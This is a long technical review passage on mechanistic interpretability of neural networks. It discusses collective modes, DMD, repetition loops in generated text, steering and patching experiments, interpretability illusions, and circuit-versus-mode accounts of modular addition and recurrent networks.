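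According to Fernando and Guitchounts, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found this kind of self-correction in DINOv2-Giant, a transformer that processes images. Its states converged in direction as they passed through the layers, and disturbed states recovered. This is closer to what "attractor" means, but it doesn't show whether language models do the same.

Mathematicians have proved that tokens converge in some simplified transformers. If each layer does nothing but attention, every token moves towards a weighted average of the others, and in the simplest cases they all end up in one cluster. Farid checked this in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, by scaling every token's state to length 1 and measuring the length of the average state. This length is 1 if all the tokens point the same way and near 0 if they point in unrelated directions. With random weights, it rose from 0.19 to 0.80 over the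 twelve layers, as the theory predicts. In the trained model, it started at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87. The tokens were already aligned when they entered the network, and the layers changed their alignment little. A theorem about simplified attention is therefore a poor guide to what the layers of a trained model do.

### Modes across the words of a prompt

DMD can also treat the tokens of a sentence as time steps. In *DMDINTEL*, Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026) used it to find which words lead a model to its answer. They fine-tuned three language models to classify product reviews as positive or negative and to recognise hateful posts and fake news. For each text, they recorded the output of one layer's neurons at every token, subtracted the output for an empty prompt, and fitted a linear rule that turns each token's state into the next. They kept the top five modes and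 ranked words by how much each word changed the state along these modes.

The rule omits the next word, which affects the next state and can't be determined from the current one. The same problem arises with a recurrent network reading a review, and fixed-point analysis deals with it by describing the network's response to each input separately. The rule here treats new words as if they were part of the network's own dynamics. Joshi and colleagues evaluate the ranking of words rather than how well the rule predicts the next state, so we can't tell from their results whether the modes follow the rule.

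GPT-4.1, another language model, listed the important words in each text, and the rankings were judged against these lists. Two human annotators also ranked the words in 100 texts per dataset. They agreed with GPT-4.1 about as well as with each other, except on hateful posts, where they agreed with GPT-4.1 less. DMD recovered slightly more of the listed words than PCA did. On fake news in Llama-3.2-3B, for example, it found 76% against PCA's 70%, and on negative reviews it found 68% against 66%. On hateful posts in Mistral-7B, however, PCA found more, with 67% against DMD's 65%.

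These differences are small, and the comparison favours DMD because Joshi and colleagues ran four versions of it in each setting and put the best one in the main comparison. GPT-4.1's list also shows which words a reader would think important, but the goal was to find the words the classifier used. If the classifier relied on something irrelevant, such as the length of a review, an accurate explanation would score badly.

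Joshi and colleagues ran a more direct test by blanking out the top-ranked words and measuring how far the classifier's accuracy fell. They compared DMD with PCA and with integrated gradients, a standard method that scores words by how sensitive the output is to them. Across nine combinations of model and task, removing DMD's words caused the largest fall in accuracy twice and the smallest four times. Removing PCA's words caused the largest fall four times and never the smallest. Their own figures therefore don't support their claim that their approach "consistently ranks first or second". When the test depends on the classifier itself, PCA, which ignores the order of the tokens, works better than DMD, which models it.

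### Repetition loops in generated text

Language models sometimes repeat the same phrase until they reach the length limit. Farid studied these loops in GPT-2 and Pythia-160M by having each model continue 40 prompts for 320 tokens, always selecting the highest-scoring token. For each model, 37 of the 40 texts ended in a loop, which typically repeated every 22 or 23 tokens.

Models usually choose tokens with some randomness, which a setting called the temperature, T, controls. The model divides all its scores by T before turning them into probabilities, so a low temperature makes it choose the top-scoring token almost every time. Suppose the next token in the loop has only one serious competitor, whose score is lower by a gap Δ. The chance of leaving the loop at that step is

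1 / (1 + e^(Δ/T))

With a gap Δ of 2, this is 12% at T = 1, 1.8% at T = 0.5 and 0.03% at T = 0.25. At low temperatures it is close to e^(−Δ/T), which has the same form as the Arrhenius law that chemists use for how often molecules cross an energy barrier.

When Farid plotted the escape probabilities against 1/T, the slopes matched the gaps to within about 6–7%. This match is largely expected, because the formula follows directly from how models turn scores into probabilities. The formula is useful because one run without randomness gives the chance of escape at any temperature. Random sampling from the models confirmed these calculations.

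The growth of the gap is a discovery about the models. In GPT-2, the smallest gap in a cycle had a median of 0.36 in the loop's second cycle, 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. With one competitor and T = 0.5, the chance of leaving at that step would fall from about 33% to 0.9% and then to 0.07%. Each repetition adds another copy of the phrase to the text, which makes the model more confident that the phrase will come again. For most loops, the gap then levels off:

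Δ_c = Δ_∞ − (Δ_∞ − Δ₁) e^(−(c−1)/c*)

where c is the number of the cycle, Δ_∞ is the final gap and c* sets how quickly the gap approaches it. In other words, the distance from the final value shrinks by the same factor in every cycle, just as a decaying mode does. The scores are weighted sums of the last layer's normalised state, so the gap between two of them is also a measurement along a direction in activation space. The gap comes closer to being a mode coordinate than anything else in this section.

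Farid used the three numbers in this formula, plus one constant for each model, to predict the temperature at which a loop has an even chance of surviving a given number of cycles. Measured against a calculation that used every score from the same run, the median error was 9–25% for 4 to 256 cycles and 30–50% for a single cycle.

Because the gap stops growing, every loop would eventually end if the text were long enough, though it may look permanent in a shorter text. In GPT-2, a loop has an even chance of surviving one cycle at a temperature of 0.67, but for 1,024 cycles the temperature must drop to 0.40 to give the same chance. Larger models form deeper loops, with a typical final gap of 3.0 in the Pythia model with 70 million parameters and 4.8 in the one with 1 billion.

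Farid then tried to use this account to control GPT-2 as it ran. Raising the temperature whenever a loop began reduced the share of looping texts from 68% to 6%, but 94% of the texts were still repetitive by a looser measure. Going back to the start of the loop and choosing again removed all the exact loops, but 91% of the texts were still repetitive. A third controller adjusted the temperature continuously in response to repetition and to how surprising the text was. At best, it produced about as many coherent texts as the best fixed temperature (82%).

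Farid's explanation is that all three controllers change the randomness, while the repeated phrase stays in the text and keeps leading the model to repeat it. This fits the results, but it also shows how incomplete the account is. The gap describes when a model will leave an exact loop but not the wider tendency to repeat, which is the problem users notice.

Exact loops may also matter less in newer models. Farid ran Qwen3-0.6B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before answering, on 18 school mathematics problems. At T = 0.2 it never looped exactly, but it kept returning to the same step in slightly different words, and it ran out of space on 13 of the 18 problems. No formula for the gap covers this, because there is no fixed cycle to measure.

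Anderson (2026), in *The Geometry of Thought*, looked for patterns in written reasoning, using over 25,000 examples from Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. He took the final layer's state at each token and measured whether successive steps between these states pointed the same way. The cosine between two steps is 1 if the second continues straight on and −1 if it reverses the first. It averaged about −0.4 in law, science, code and mathematics, and he concludes that reasoning is oscillatory in all these domains.

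A simpler process gives the same number. If successive states were unrelated, the average would be about −0.5, because a step towards an unusual state is normally followed by a step away from it. If each state kept a fifth of the previous one and the rest were new, the average would be −0.4. The eigenvalue would then be 0.2, which means the pattern fades quickly and doesn't oscillate. The measurement therefore can't distinguish a rhythm in the model's reasoning from ordinary variation between one word and the next.

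### What has been tested on a running model

Most of this work describes recorded activity or a linear approximation to it. The topic fingerprints and the narrowing across layers are real patterns, and the narrowing results largely from training, but neither is evidence that a model computes through a few modes. Kayal and Dashti's rule also predicts the next layer's state somewhat better than assuming no change, and Farid's rule predicts how long an exact loop will last.

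The experiments on running models blanked out words or changed the temperature, but none pushed the activity along a proposed mode to see whether the push grew or faded at the predicted rate. Farid lists a version of this test as an open problem, asking whether a linear rule fitted to the residual stream can predict an intervention's effect several layers later.

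## Do collective modes cause behaviour or only summarise it?

The strength of a collective mode could predict what a network will do without helping to cause it. A speedometer similarly predicts how soon a car will arrive, but pushing the needle by hand doesn't make the car go faster. To test whether a mode affects behaviour, researchers have to change it while the network runs.

### Adding, removing and swapping a pattern

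Let h be the network's activation state and v a direction scaled to length 1. The strength of the pattern is v·h, the sum of the activations weighted by v. Researchers can change it in three ways:

add: h becomes h + αv

remove: h becomes h − (v·h)v

swap: h_B becomes h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

A swap takes h_A and h_B from runs on two different inputs and sets the pattern's strength in run B to its value in run A. This is activation patching applied to one direction.

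If adding a pattern changes the output, later parts of the network can respond to that pattern. They may never respond to it in ordinary use, because researchers choose the strength α and can make it larger than any natural value. Removing the pattern tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Swapping it tests whether it carries the difference between inputs A and B. If the pattern is a mode, a change in its strength should also grow or fade at the predicted rate. Most experiments so far have skipped this last check, so they test the effect of a direction without testing whether it is a mode.

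The share of variance that a collective mode explains does not show whether the mode causes behaviour. Researchers calculate it from a layer's recorded states, so it would be the same even if they cut every connection leading out of that layer.

The formula for removal can also fail in non-normal networks, where some patterns drive others without being driven back. In the earlier example with J = [[0.8, 2], [0, 0.5]], the slower mode is visible only in neuron 1, but its coordinate is x₁ + 6.67x₂. If the state is (0, 1), removing the direction (1, 0) changes nothing, because neuron 1 is already at zero. Yet the mode is strongly present, with a coordinate of 6.67, and one step later neuron 1 has risen to 2. To remove this mode and leave the other alone, we have to subtract 6.67 × (1, 0), which moves the state a long way, to (−6.67, 1).

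### Information that a model may not use

*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) is a recent example of how much one can read from activity without changing it. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B questions with several candidate answers and recorded the residual stream for each candidate. They then trained a separate detector to pick the correct answer from three kinds of information: how the state changed from layer to layer, which of 128 learned regions it ended up in, and which way it pointed at six of the layers.

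After training on one set of science questions, the detector picked the correct answer 75.2% of the time on seven other benchmarks. A detector that used only the changes between layers scored 63.2%, and a standard linear classifier on one layer scored 64.1%. The position of the state therefore contains information about correctness that the changes between layers don't.

The experiment changed nothing inside the model, so it can't establish that the model uses this information. One comparison suggests that the model often doesn't. On eight reasoning benchmarks, the answer the model rated most probable was correct 55.1% of the time on average, while the detector's choice was correct 73.1% of the time. This comparison gives the detector an advantage, because it had trained on labelled answers and because probable text isn't always correct. On three tests where the wrong options differed from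 the right one by a single fact, the model's probabilities did better than the detector.

### Adding directions to a language model

Zou and colleagues also changed the activity they measured. In their best-known experiment, they added vectors for honesty to a Llama 2 chat model with 13 billion parameters. Its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, rose from 35.9% to 54.0%. They calculated a new vector for each question from the difference between the model's activity with an honest prompt and with a dishonest one. Using the same vector for every question improved accuracy less. The model clearly responds to such vectors, but adding a vector calculated from an instruction to be honest may work much like giving the instruction itself.

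Hu, Liu and colleagues applied the idea to step-by-step reasoning in *Understanding Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought from the Hopfieldian View* (2024). They ran questions with and without a phrase such as "let's think step by step", took the difference between the two activation states, and used PCA to find the main direction of the differences. They then added that direction in the last five layers while the model answered questions without the phrase.

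| Accuracy | Plain question | Direction added | "Step by step" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, GSM8K (mathematics) | 26.00% | 26.23% | 26.31% |
| Llama-2-7B, SVAMP (mathematics) | 54.00% | 54.33% | 46.00% |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 73.31% | 74.83% | 74.45% |
| Llama-3-8B, SVAMP | 80.67% | 83.33% | 82.33% |
| Llama-3-8B, coin flips | 68.90% | 76.35% | 90.45% |

Most of these gains are tiny, since 0.33 points is one question in 300. Hu and colleagues also chose the strength of the push separately for each dataset by its effect on accuracy, which would produce small gains even with a useless direction. Their main results include no comparison with a random direction. The coin-flip result is larger, but the direction achieved only about a third of the gain from the prompt, so most of the prompt's effect lies outside this direction. Despite the paper's title, Hu and colleagues leave attractors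 to future work, and they don't test whether the direction's strength follows a rule of its own.

### Finding patterns by their effects

PCA picks out patterns that vary a lot. Another approach is to look from the start for patterns that affect the output. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called CODEC. It first estimates each unit's contribution to the network's top answer, using much the same shortcut that circuit researchers use for patching. The unit's activation is multiplied by the slope of the answer's score with respect to that activation. If the activation is 2 and the slope is −3, the contribution is −6, so the unit lowers the answer's score even though it is highly active. For most of their results, Melander and colleagues averaged the slope over ten steps from a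 blank input to the real one. They then trained a sparse autoencoder to describe the contributions as combinations of a few recurring groups, which they call contribution modes.

They tested the method on ResNet-50, an image classifier, with 50,000 photographs. For each of 1,000 classes, they found the contribution mode that best matched the class and silenced the channels with the most weight in it. (A channel is a set of units that respond to the same feature in different parts of the image.) Silencing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two modes that best matched the black widow spider class, greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left others largely unaffected. When they kept only these channels, the network could still recognise black widows but not much else. Across the classes, channels chosen by contribution worked better in both tests than channels chosen by activation.

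The difference was most striking in a vision transformer. In its deeper layers, silencing the channels most active for a class often hurt other classes more than that class. The channels that best indicated a class could therefore be making the network less likely to choose it, which measuring activity alone would not reveal. However, the overall effects were weaker than in ResNet-50, and Melander and colleagues have so far measured only CODEC's running time on a language model.

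These experiments are good evidence about groups of channels but not about collective modes, because a contribution mode has no rule for how its strength changes. Silencing whole channels also removes everything those channels do outside the pattern.

### Swapping concepts inside Claude

The most extensive interventions on directions in a language model come from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026. Its authors looked for directions that make Claude more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ, they averaged the Jacobian from that layer to the last one over 1,000 texts:

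J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here t is the token where the disturbance occurs, and t′ is the same token or a later one. Multiplying J_ℓ by the matrix that turns final states into word scores gives one direction for each token in Claude's vocabulary. There are more of these directions than dimensions in the residual stream, so combinations of them could produce any state. The researchers therefore define the "J-space" as the states that combine only a few directions, usually at most 25, with positive weights. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in Claude's activity.

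In one experiment, the researchers asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When they swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

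The "spider" direction might have contained a little of the answer "8". To check, the researchers also swapped the directions for the answers. The spider swap took effect earlier than the answer swap, by about 17% of the model's depth, as expected if Claude first identifies the animal and then retrieves its number of legs.

They then compared the J-space with the rest of the activity. For each hidden intermediate concept, they averaged Claude's activity over varied questions that imply it and subtracted the average over all the concepts. They split the result into a part inside the J-space, which held roughly 10–15% of the variance, and a part outside it.

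| Swap on 90 two-step questions | Answer changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| Part inside the J-space | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space strengths held at their original values | 6% |

The small part has the larger effect. The last row suggests that the remainder works mostly by changing the J-space in later layers.

The researchers chose the directions for their effect on the words Claude says, and this accounts for some of the advantage. The two-step questions are a better test, because the researchers chose the "spider" direction for its effect on whether Claude says "spider", not on whether it says "8".

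Other experiments show that the same direction can cause behaviour in one task and merely be active during another. Claude read Spanish passages, and the researchers swapped the "Spanish" and "French" directions while it processed the question that followed. When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, Claude answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The "Spanish" direction was active in both tasks, but the swap affected only the first. The results were similar across eight passages.

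The researchers also suppressed the ten most active J-space directions at each token, excluding those for words Claude was about to say. According to Anthropic, Claude still interacted normally but lost its "higher-order cognitive functions". This supports a causal role for the J-space as a whole.

The J-space directions are features rather than modes, since the researchers didn't fit a rule for how their strengths change. In the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the directions for 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in that order through the layers, and patching confirmed that each mattered at about the depth where it appeared. This is the nearest thing to a time course, but it is a sequence of different patterns, each replacing the last, rather than one pattern that grows or fades.

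### Waking a dormant pathway

Even a successful swap may not show that a network uses a direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains why with a two-dimensional argument.

In a hypothetical network with two neurons, a and b, the output depends only on b. Input A produces the state (1, 0) and input B produces (−1, 0). Neuron a distinguishes the inputs but can't affect the output, so it is disconnected. Neuron b can affect the output but is zero for both inputs, so it is dormant. Patching from run A into run B along v = (0.71, 0.71), the direction halfway between the two neurons, changes only the state's component along v. That component is 0.71 in A and −0.71 in B, so the patch adds 1.41 × v, or (1, 1), to the state in run B.

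| What we patch from A into B | State in run B | Value of b |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Neuron a | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Neuron b | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Both neurons | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The direction v | (0, 1) | 1 |

Patching v changes the output, although patching the entire state does not. This happens because patching v transfers some of the variation in a to b, which never varies on its own. Removing v also activates b, because it turns (−1, 0) into (−0.5, 0.5).

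The result can look exactly like a real mechanism. Makelov and colleagues describe a network with three hidden neurons that turns an input x into the state (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second neuron plus the third. The second neuron is normally 0, so the output depends only on the third. If x is 1 and we patch in the third neuron's value from a run where x is 5, the output becomes 5. If we instead patch along the direction halfway between the first two neurons, the state becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is again 5.

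Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small on the indirect object identification task, where the model completes sentences about Mary and John. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this to predict "Mary". The MLP block in layer 8 appeared to contribute little. Makelov and colleagues searched that block, and the residual stream just after it, for the direction that would most change the answer when patched. They then split the MLP direction into a part that the block's output weights map to zero and a part that they don't, and made a similar split for the residual stream direction.

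| What they patched | Fall in the margin for the right name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Best direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, ignored part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Best direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, ignored part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the MLP block shows both warning signs from the two-neuron example. It has a large effect even though patching the whole block has none, and most of the effect disappears without the part that the output weights ignore. The direction in the residual stream shows neither sign. Such illusions may be common in MLP blocks, because the output weights in GPT-2 Small ignore at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions of the block's activity.

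One could also interpret the two-neuron example as a network with two real pathways that normally cancel. Swapping the direction (0.71, −0.71) would lower b by exactly as much as swapping v raises it. Makelov and colleagues consider such cancelling pathways unlikely in language models, because perfectly balanced pairs would have to exist in almost every MLP block between two communicating parts.

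Wu, Geiger and colleagues object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that the definition of an illusion is so broad that it includes intuitive and desirable explanations. We can see the difficulty by describing the three-neuron network's state with new axes, one of which is the supposedly illusory direction. The other two are (1, −1, 2), which varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and (−1, 1, 1), which would affect the output but never varies. In this description, the illusory direction carries the signal and the other two are the disconnected and dormant pair. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in their small network. They answer that in a transformer the new axes would have to mix an MLP block's activity with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model.

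Wu and colleagues also attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The choice of measure matters, since the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the margin because several parts of the model contribute to this signal, and three parts that each halved the margin would together reliably change the answer. Wu and colleagues' reply weakens the claim that every direction with an ignored part is suspect, but it doesn't explain why patching the whole MLP block has no effect. That result remains good evidence that the block doesn't normally carry the signal.

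The J-space experiments are less exposed to this problem. They change the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues think illusions are less likely. The researchers also calculated the J-space directions from effects on the output, which excludes anything with no average effect. This protects against illusions only to the extent that the averaged linear approximation is accurate.

### States the network never visits

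In the two-neuron example, the patch produced the state (0, 1), which is perpendicular to both natural states. Its strength along v and its component perpendicular to v each occur naturally, but never together. The patch in GPT-2 Small also took the MLP block's activity outside its usual range. A non-linear network may respond to such a state in ways that reveal little about its ordinary behaviour.

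Adding a large vector carries the greatest risk of putting the network in an unusual state. Hu and colleagues found that accuracy first rose and then fell as they altered more layers, and they attribute the fall to lost information about the question. Researchers can reduce the risk by using small vectors, comparing their effects with those of random vectors of the same length, and checking how far the altered state is from recorded ones. A test for an attractor, however, needs an unusual state, because it checks whether the network returns from that state.

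Experiments on brains have tested some of these predictions more directly than experiments on language models have. In *Neural constraints on learning* (2014), Sadtler, Quick and colleagues let monkeys move a cursor with activity recorded from their motor cortex. Most of this activity consisted of combinations of about ten patterns. When the researchers changed the controls to require new combinations of those patterns, the monkeys usually learned within hours. They learned much less well when the controls required activity outside the patterns. In *Dynamical constraints on neural population activity* (2025), Oby, Degenhart and colleagues asked monkeys to produce a natural sequence of activity in reverse, which they couldn't do even with visual feedback and rewards. This is evidence that the order of the activity comes from the brain's own connections, but the researchers changed the task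 rather than the activity itself.

Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, changed the activity directly by using light to stimulate a few chosen neurons in the hypothalamus of mice that were watching other mice fight. Stimulating neurons that contribute to the slow mode moved the activity along the line, where it stayed after the light went off, and later pulses moved it further. When they stimulated neurons that push the activity off the line, it returned to the line. No one has yet run this test on language models. Because the mice were only watching, the experiment shows that the mode shapes its own later activity, but not that it makes a mouse attack.

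## What happens when the same network is explained both ways?

For most of the networks described so far, researchers have offered either a circuit or a set of modes, so we can't check one explanation against the other. A few small networks, and one behaviour of a large language model, have been explained both ways. Simple arithmetic turned the circuit into modes in the two-neuron network, but for a trained network researchers have to find the translation and then test it.

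### Adding on a circle

In addition modulo p, sums start again from zero when they reach p, as the hours on a clock do at 12. With p = 7, 3 + 5 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs as training examples. They then worked out its algorithm from the weights.

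The network places every number on a circle. At frequency k, the number a has the angle 2πka/p, and the network represents this angle by its cosine and sine. To add two numbers, it adds their angles A and B, using the identities

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

Each possible answer c then gets the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

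For p = 7, a = 3, b = 5 and k = 1, the cosines of the two angles are −0.901 and −0.223, and the sines are 0.434 and −0.975. The identities give a cosine of 0.623 and a sine of 0.782 for the sum, the angle that represents 1. The first row of the table shows the resulting scores, and the second row shows the scores for k = 2.

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
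| k = 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| k = 2 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Total | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

One frequency is enough to identify the right answer, but adding a second increases that answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer from 0.38 to 1.60. With p = 113, a single frequency would give a lead of only 0.0015. The trained network adds up five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

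In the circuit account, the embedding, which turns each number into the network's first list of activations, supplies the sines and cosines. Attention heads and MLP neurons multiply them, and the output weights turn the results into scores. Nanda and colleagues fitted each neuron's activation with products of sines and cosines at a single frequency. For 433 of the 512 neurons, the fit explained over 85% of the variance. These neurons form groups by frequency, such as the 44 neurons for frequency 14, and each group's output weights contain almost only that group's frequency.

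The mode account uses only ten numbers, the cosine and sine of the summed angle at each of the five frequencies. Each number is a weighted sum of neuron activations. These waves are modes because they are eigenvectors of the rule "add b". Each addition of b turns the point for frequency k through the same angle, independently of the other frequencies. But the network applies this rule only once per run, so we can't watch a mode persist as we can in a recurrent network.

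Translating between the two accounts requires little more than a list of which neurons belong to which frequency, because this network happens to represent different frequencies in mostly separate neurons.

Nanda and colleagues tested the account by changing the network and measuring its loss, which is lower when the network assigns more probability to the right answers.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
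| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons' activations with the fitted waves | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP activations | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Without the ten directions, the network does worse than if it gave all 113 answers equal probability, which would produce a loss of 4.73. Removing everything else slightly improves its performance. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also raises the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency does no harm.

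We can use the neuron groups to choose which neurons to silence if we want to remove one frequency. The waves are more useful for following the network's training. The network soon got all its training pairs right but failed on new pairs for thousands of rounds, then suddenly improved, a pattern called grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured how well earlier versions of the network did with only the five frequencies, and found that the wave mechanism began to grow after about 1,400 rounds. The sudden improvement came after about 9,400 rounds, when weight decay (a rule that steadily shrinks all weights during training) removed the memorised answers. We could not have found this delay from a list of neurons in the finished network.

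### Do circuit methods miss the modes of training?

*Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (Xu, 2026) claims that training has "functional modes" that standard circuit methods can't detect. These modes are patterns of change in the weights rather than patterns of activity.

Xu trained two-layer transformers on arithmetic modulo 97, then took 20 successive updates to the attention weights and found the directions in which the weights moved most. Xu nudged the weights along each direction, measured how far the residual stream moved for every pair (a, b), and averaged the results over pairs with the same sum. F is the share of power at the strongest frequency in the pattern of these averages.

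| Direction for addition | Strongest frequency | F |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (leading) | 26 | 0.33 |
| 2 (leading) | 26 | 0.16 |
| 3 (leading) | 25 | 0.40 |
| 4 (lower) | 8 | 0.18 |
| 5 (lower) | 26 | 0.12 |

Xu compares these figures with 0.021, the share each of the 48 frequencies would have if the power were spread evenly. But F is the largest of the 48 shares, and in random noise the largest would average about 0.09. The highest value is therefore about four times what is expected by chance, rather than 19 times. Directions 1 and 3 still stand out, but direction 2 has a lower F than direction 4, which is supposed to be less structured.

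Subtraction needs the same waves as addition, with only a change of sign, but its leading directions had no higher F than the lower ones, which Xu reports as a negative result. For x² + y², none of the five sets of waves Xu tried produced a dominant frequency.

The claim that circuit methods miss these modes depends on three tests. Xu found that the directions are not concentrated in one attention head, that small weight changes along them affect about 40 dimensions of activity, and that they don't share sparse-autoencoder features more than random directions do. These tests show that the weight changes are spread out, but that doesn't mean circuit analysis misses the frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found theirs by looking for waves in the embedding, neurons and output weights, which doesn't require the frequencies to be in one head.

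Xu accepts that circuit analysis finds Fourier structure in trained networks, and says that the same frequencies appear during training. The evidence that they are the same is weak, because Xu reports no frequency analysis of the trained networks' own weights, and describes Nanda and colleagues' network as adding modulo 97 with frequency 25, which doesn't match their main network. Agreement between two separate networks would mean little anyway, since the task doesn't favour any frequency. If we relabel every number x as 2x, addition still works and the frequencies swap places.

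Multiplication is a better test of the claim. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), earlier studies found that networks trained to multiply seemed to use all frequencies, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm. The paper argues that those studies used the wrong waves. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so every nonzero number can be written as a power of 3, and multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. For example, 3 × 5 = 3¹ × 3⁵ = 3⁶, which is 1. With waves over the exponents, the embedding uses only a few frequencies and the neurons again group by frequency.

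Xu used the same change of waves for multiplication, which raised F for the leading direction from 0.054 to 0.32. The choice of waves revealed the structure in both studies, and circuit researchers can make that choice too.

Training modes might still matter as causes. In *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, Xu (2026) removed the two leading directions from the attention weights of a network that tracks how deeply brackets are nested. Its accuracy fell by 26 to 62 percentage points, while removing random directions had no effect. Yet moving the weights along the leading direction barely changed the output. According to Xu, this is because the network depends on which way the direction points but not on how far the weights have moved along it.

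Weight decay may provide a simpler explanation. Xu found that at the moment of grokking, about 95% of the movement along this direction came from weight decay, which pushes the weights straight towards zero. The direction may therefore point largely along the weights, so removing it would delete much of the network, while removing a random direction would delete almost none of it. Xu's control removed the same number of directions, but a fair control would also remove the same amount of weight.

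*Mode Dynamics* (Honarvar, 2026) reports a better-controlled experiment, in which a small transformer had to find an earlier occurrence of a token and output the token that followed it. Suppressing the leading directions of weight change during training made the transformer do worse on new sequences, while suppressing other directions, matched for the amount of movement, did not. This is good evidence that a few directions of weight change can affect what a network learns, but explaining how a network learns is different from explaining how it computes once trained.

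Linking the two accounts would require explaining why training produces waves at all. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) attempts this for modular addition by working from statistics of the training examples to the updates of individual weights, without assuming the waves at the start.

### A small circuit inside a large network

In modular addition, the modes happened to line up with groups of neurons. *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks* (Langdon and Engel, 2025) presents a method for recurrent networks whose modes don't line up this way. The paper's main network has 50 units and performs a version of Mante and colleagues' task, in which it reports either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a cue.

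They fit a circuit of eight nodes to this network, with two nodes each for context, motion, colour and choice. Every node corresponds to a pattern across all 50 units. If x lists the activity of the nodes and y the activity of the units, then

y = Qx

where each column of Q is one node's pattern. The nodes act on each other through a small matrix of connections w:

rate of change of x = −x + f(wx + input)

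where f replaces negative values with zero. A fitting program adjusts Q and the connections together until the small circuit reproduces the large network's activity and performs the task. The fitted circuit explained 96% of the variance in activity on test data.

The eight nodes are collective modes because each is a shared pattern and their strengths together follow a rule. That rule consists of connections between the nodes, so the model is also a circuit. In the fitted circuit, the motion and colour nodes excite the matching choice nodes, the motion-context node inhibits the colour nodes, and the colour-context node inhibits the motion nodes.

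If the fit is right, the large network's weights W and the small circuit's connections should satisfy

QᵀWQ = w

We can check this equation on the two-neuron network from the start. Let its latent circuit have one node, with the pattern (0.71, 0.71). Then QᵀWQ is 0.9, so the node keeps 0.9 of its activity at each step, as the sum of the two neurons does. Now suppose we want it to keep only 0.8. We have to subtract 0.05 from all four weights, which gives

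W = [[0.55, 0.25], [0.25, 0.55]]

The eigenvalues are now 0.8 and 0.3. One connection in the small circuit and every weight in the large network have changed, but the other mode is the same. In Langdon and Engel's network, changing one connection in the small circuit likewise corresponds to a coordinated change across the 50 × 50 weight matrix, of the rank-one form that low-rank networks use.

The fitting program never had access to the large network's weights, so comparing QᵀWQ with the fitted connections is a real test of the equation. When Langdon and Engel made this comparison, the entries had a correlation of 0.89.

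They then tested whether the effects of changing the small circuit predict the effects of corresponding changes to the large network. Weakening the small circuit's inhibition from the motion-context node to the colour nodes made colour affect choices when only motion should count, and the corresponding change to the large network's weights had a similar effect. Weakening the connection from the red node to the right-hand choice made both networks choose right less often when colour was relevant.

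Fixed-point analysis of the same networks gives the other explanation. Langdon and Engel found the selection vector that Mante and colleagues had described, and they conclude that it is a local linear description of the inhibitory circuit. This makes sense, because inhibition can silence some units, which changes the Jacobian. Near a fixed point, the selection vector predicts how much of a small pulse the network will keep, but as in the two-neuron network, the circuit is the better guide to the effect of weakening a connection.

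The two explanations seemed to conflict over whether the network suppresses irrelevant information. Langdon and Engel trained a linear decoder to read the direction of motion from the network's activity. The motion signal along the decoder's direction was equally strong in both contexts, but the signal along the latent circuit's motion direction was much weaker when motion was irrelevant. They then pushed the activity along each direction by the same amount. Pushing along the circuit's direction shifted the network's choices, while pushing along the decoder's direction had little effect.

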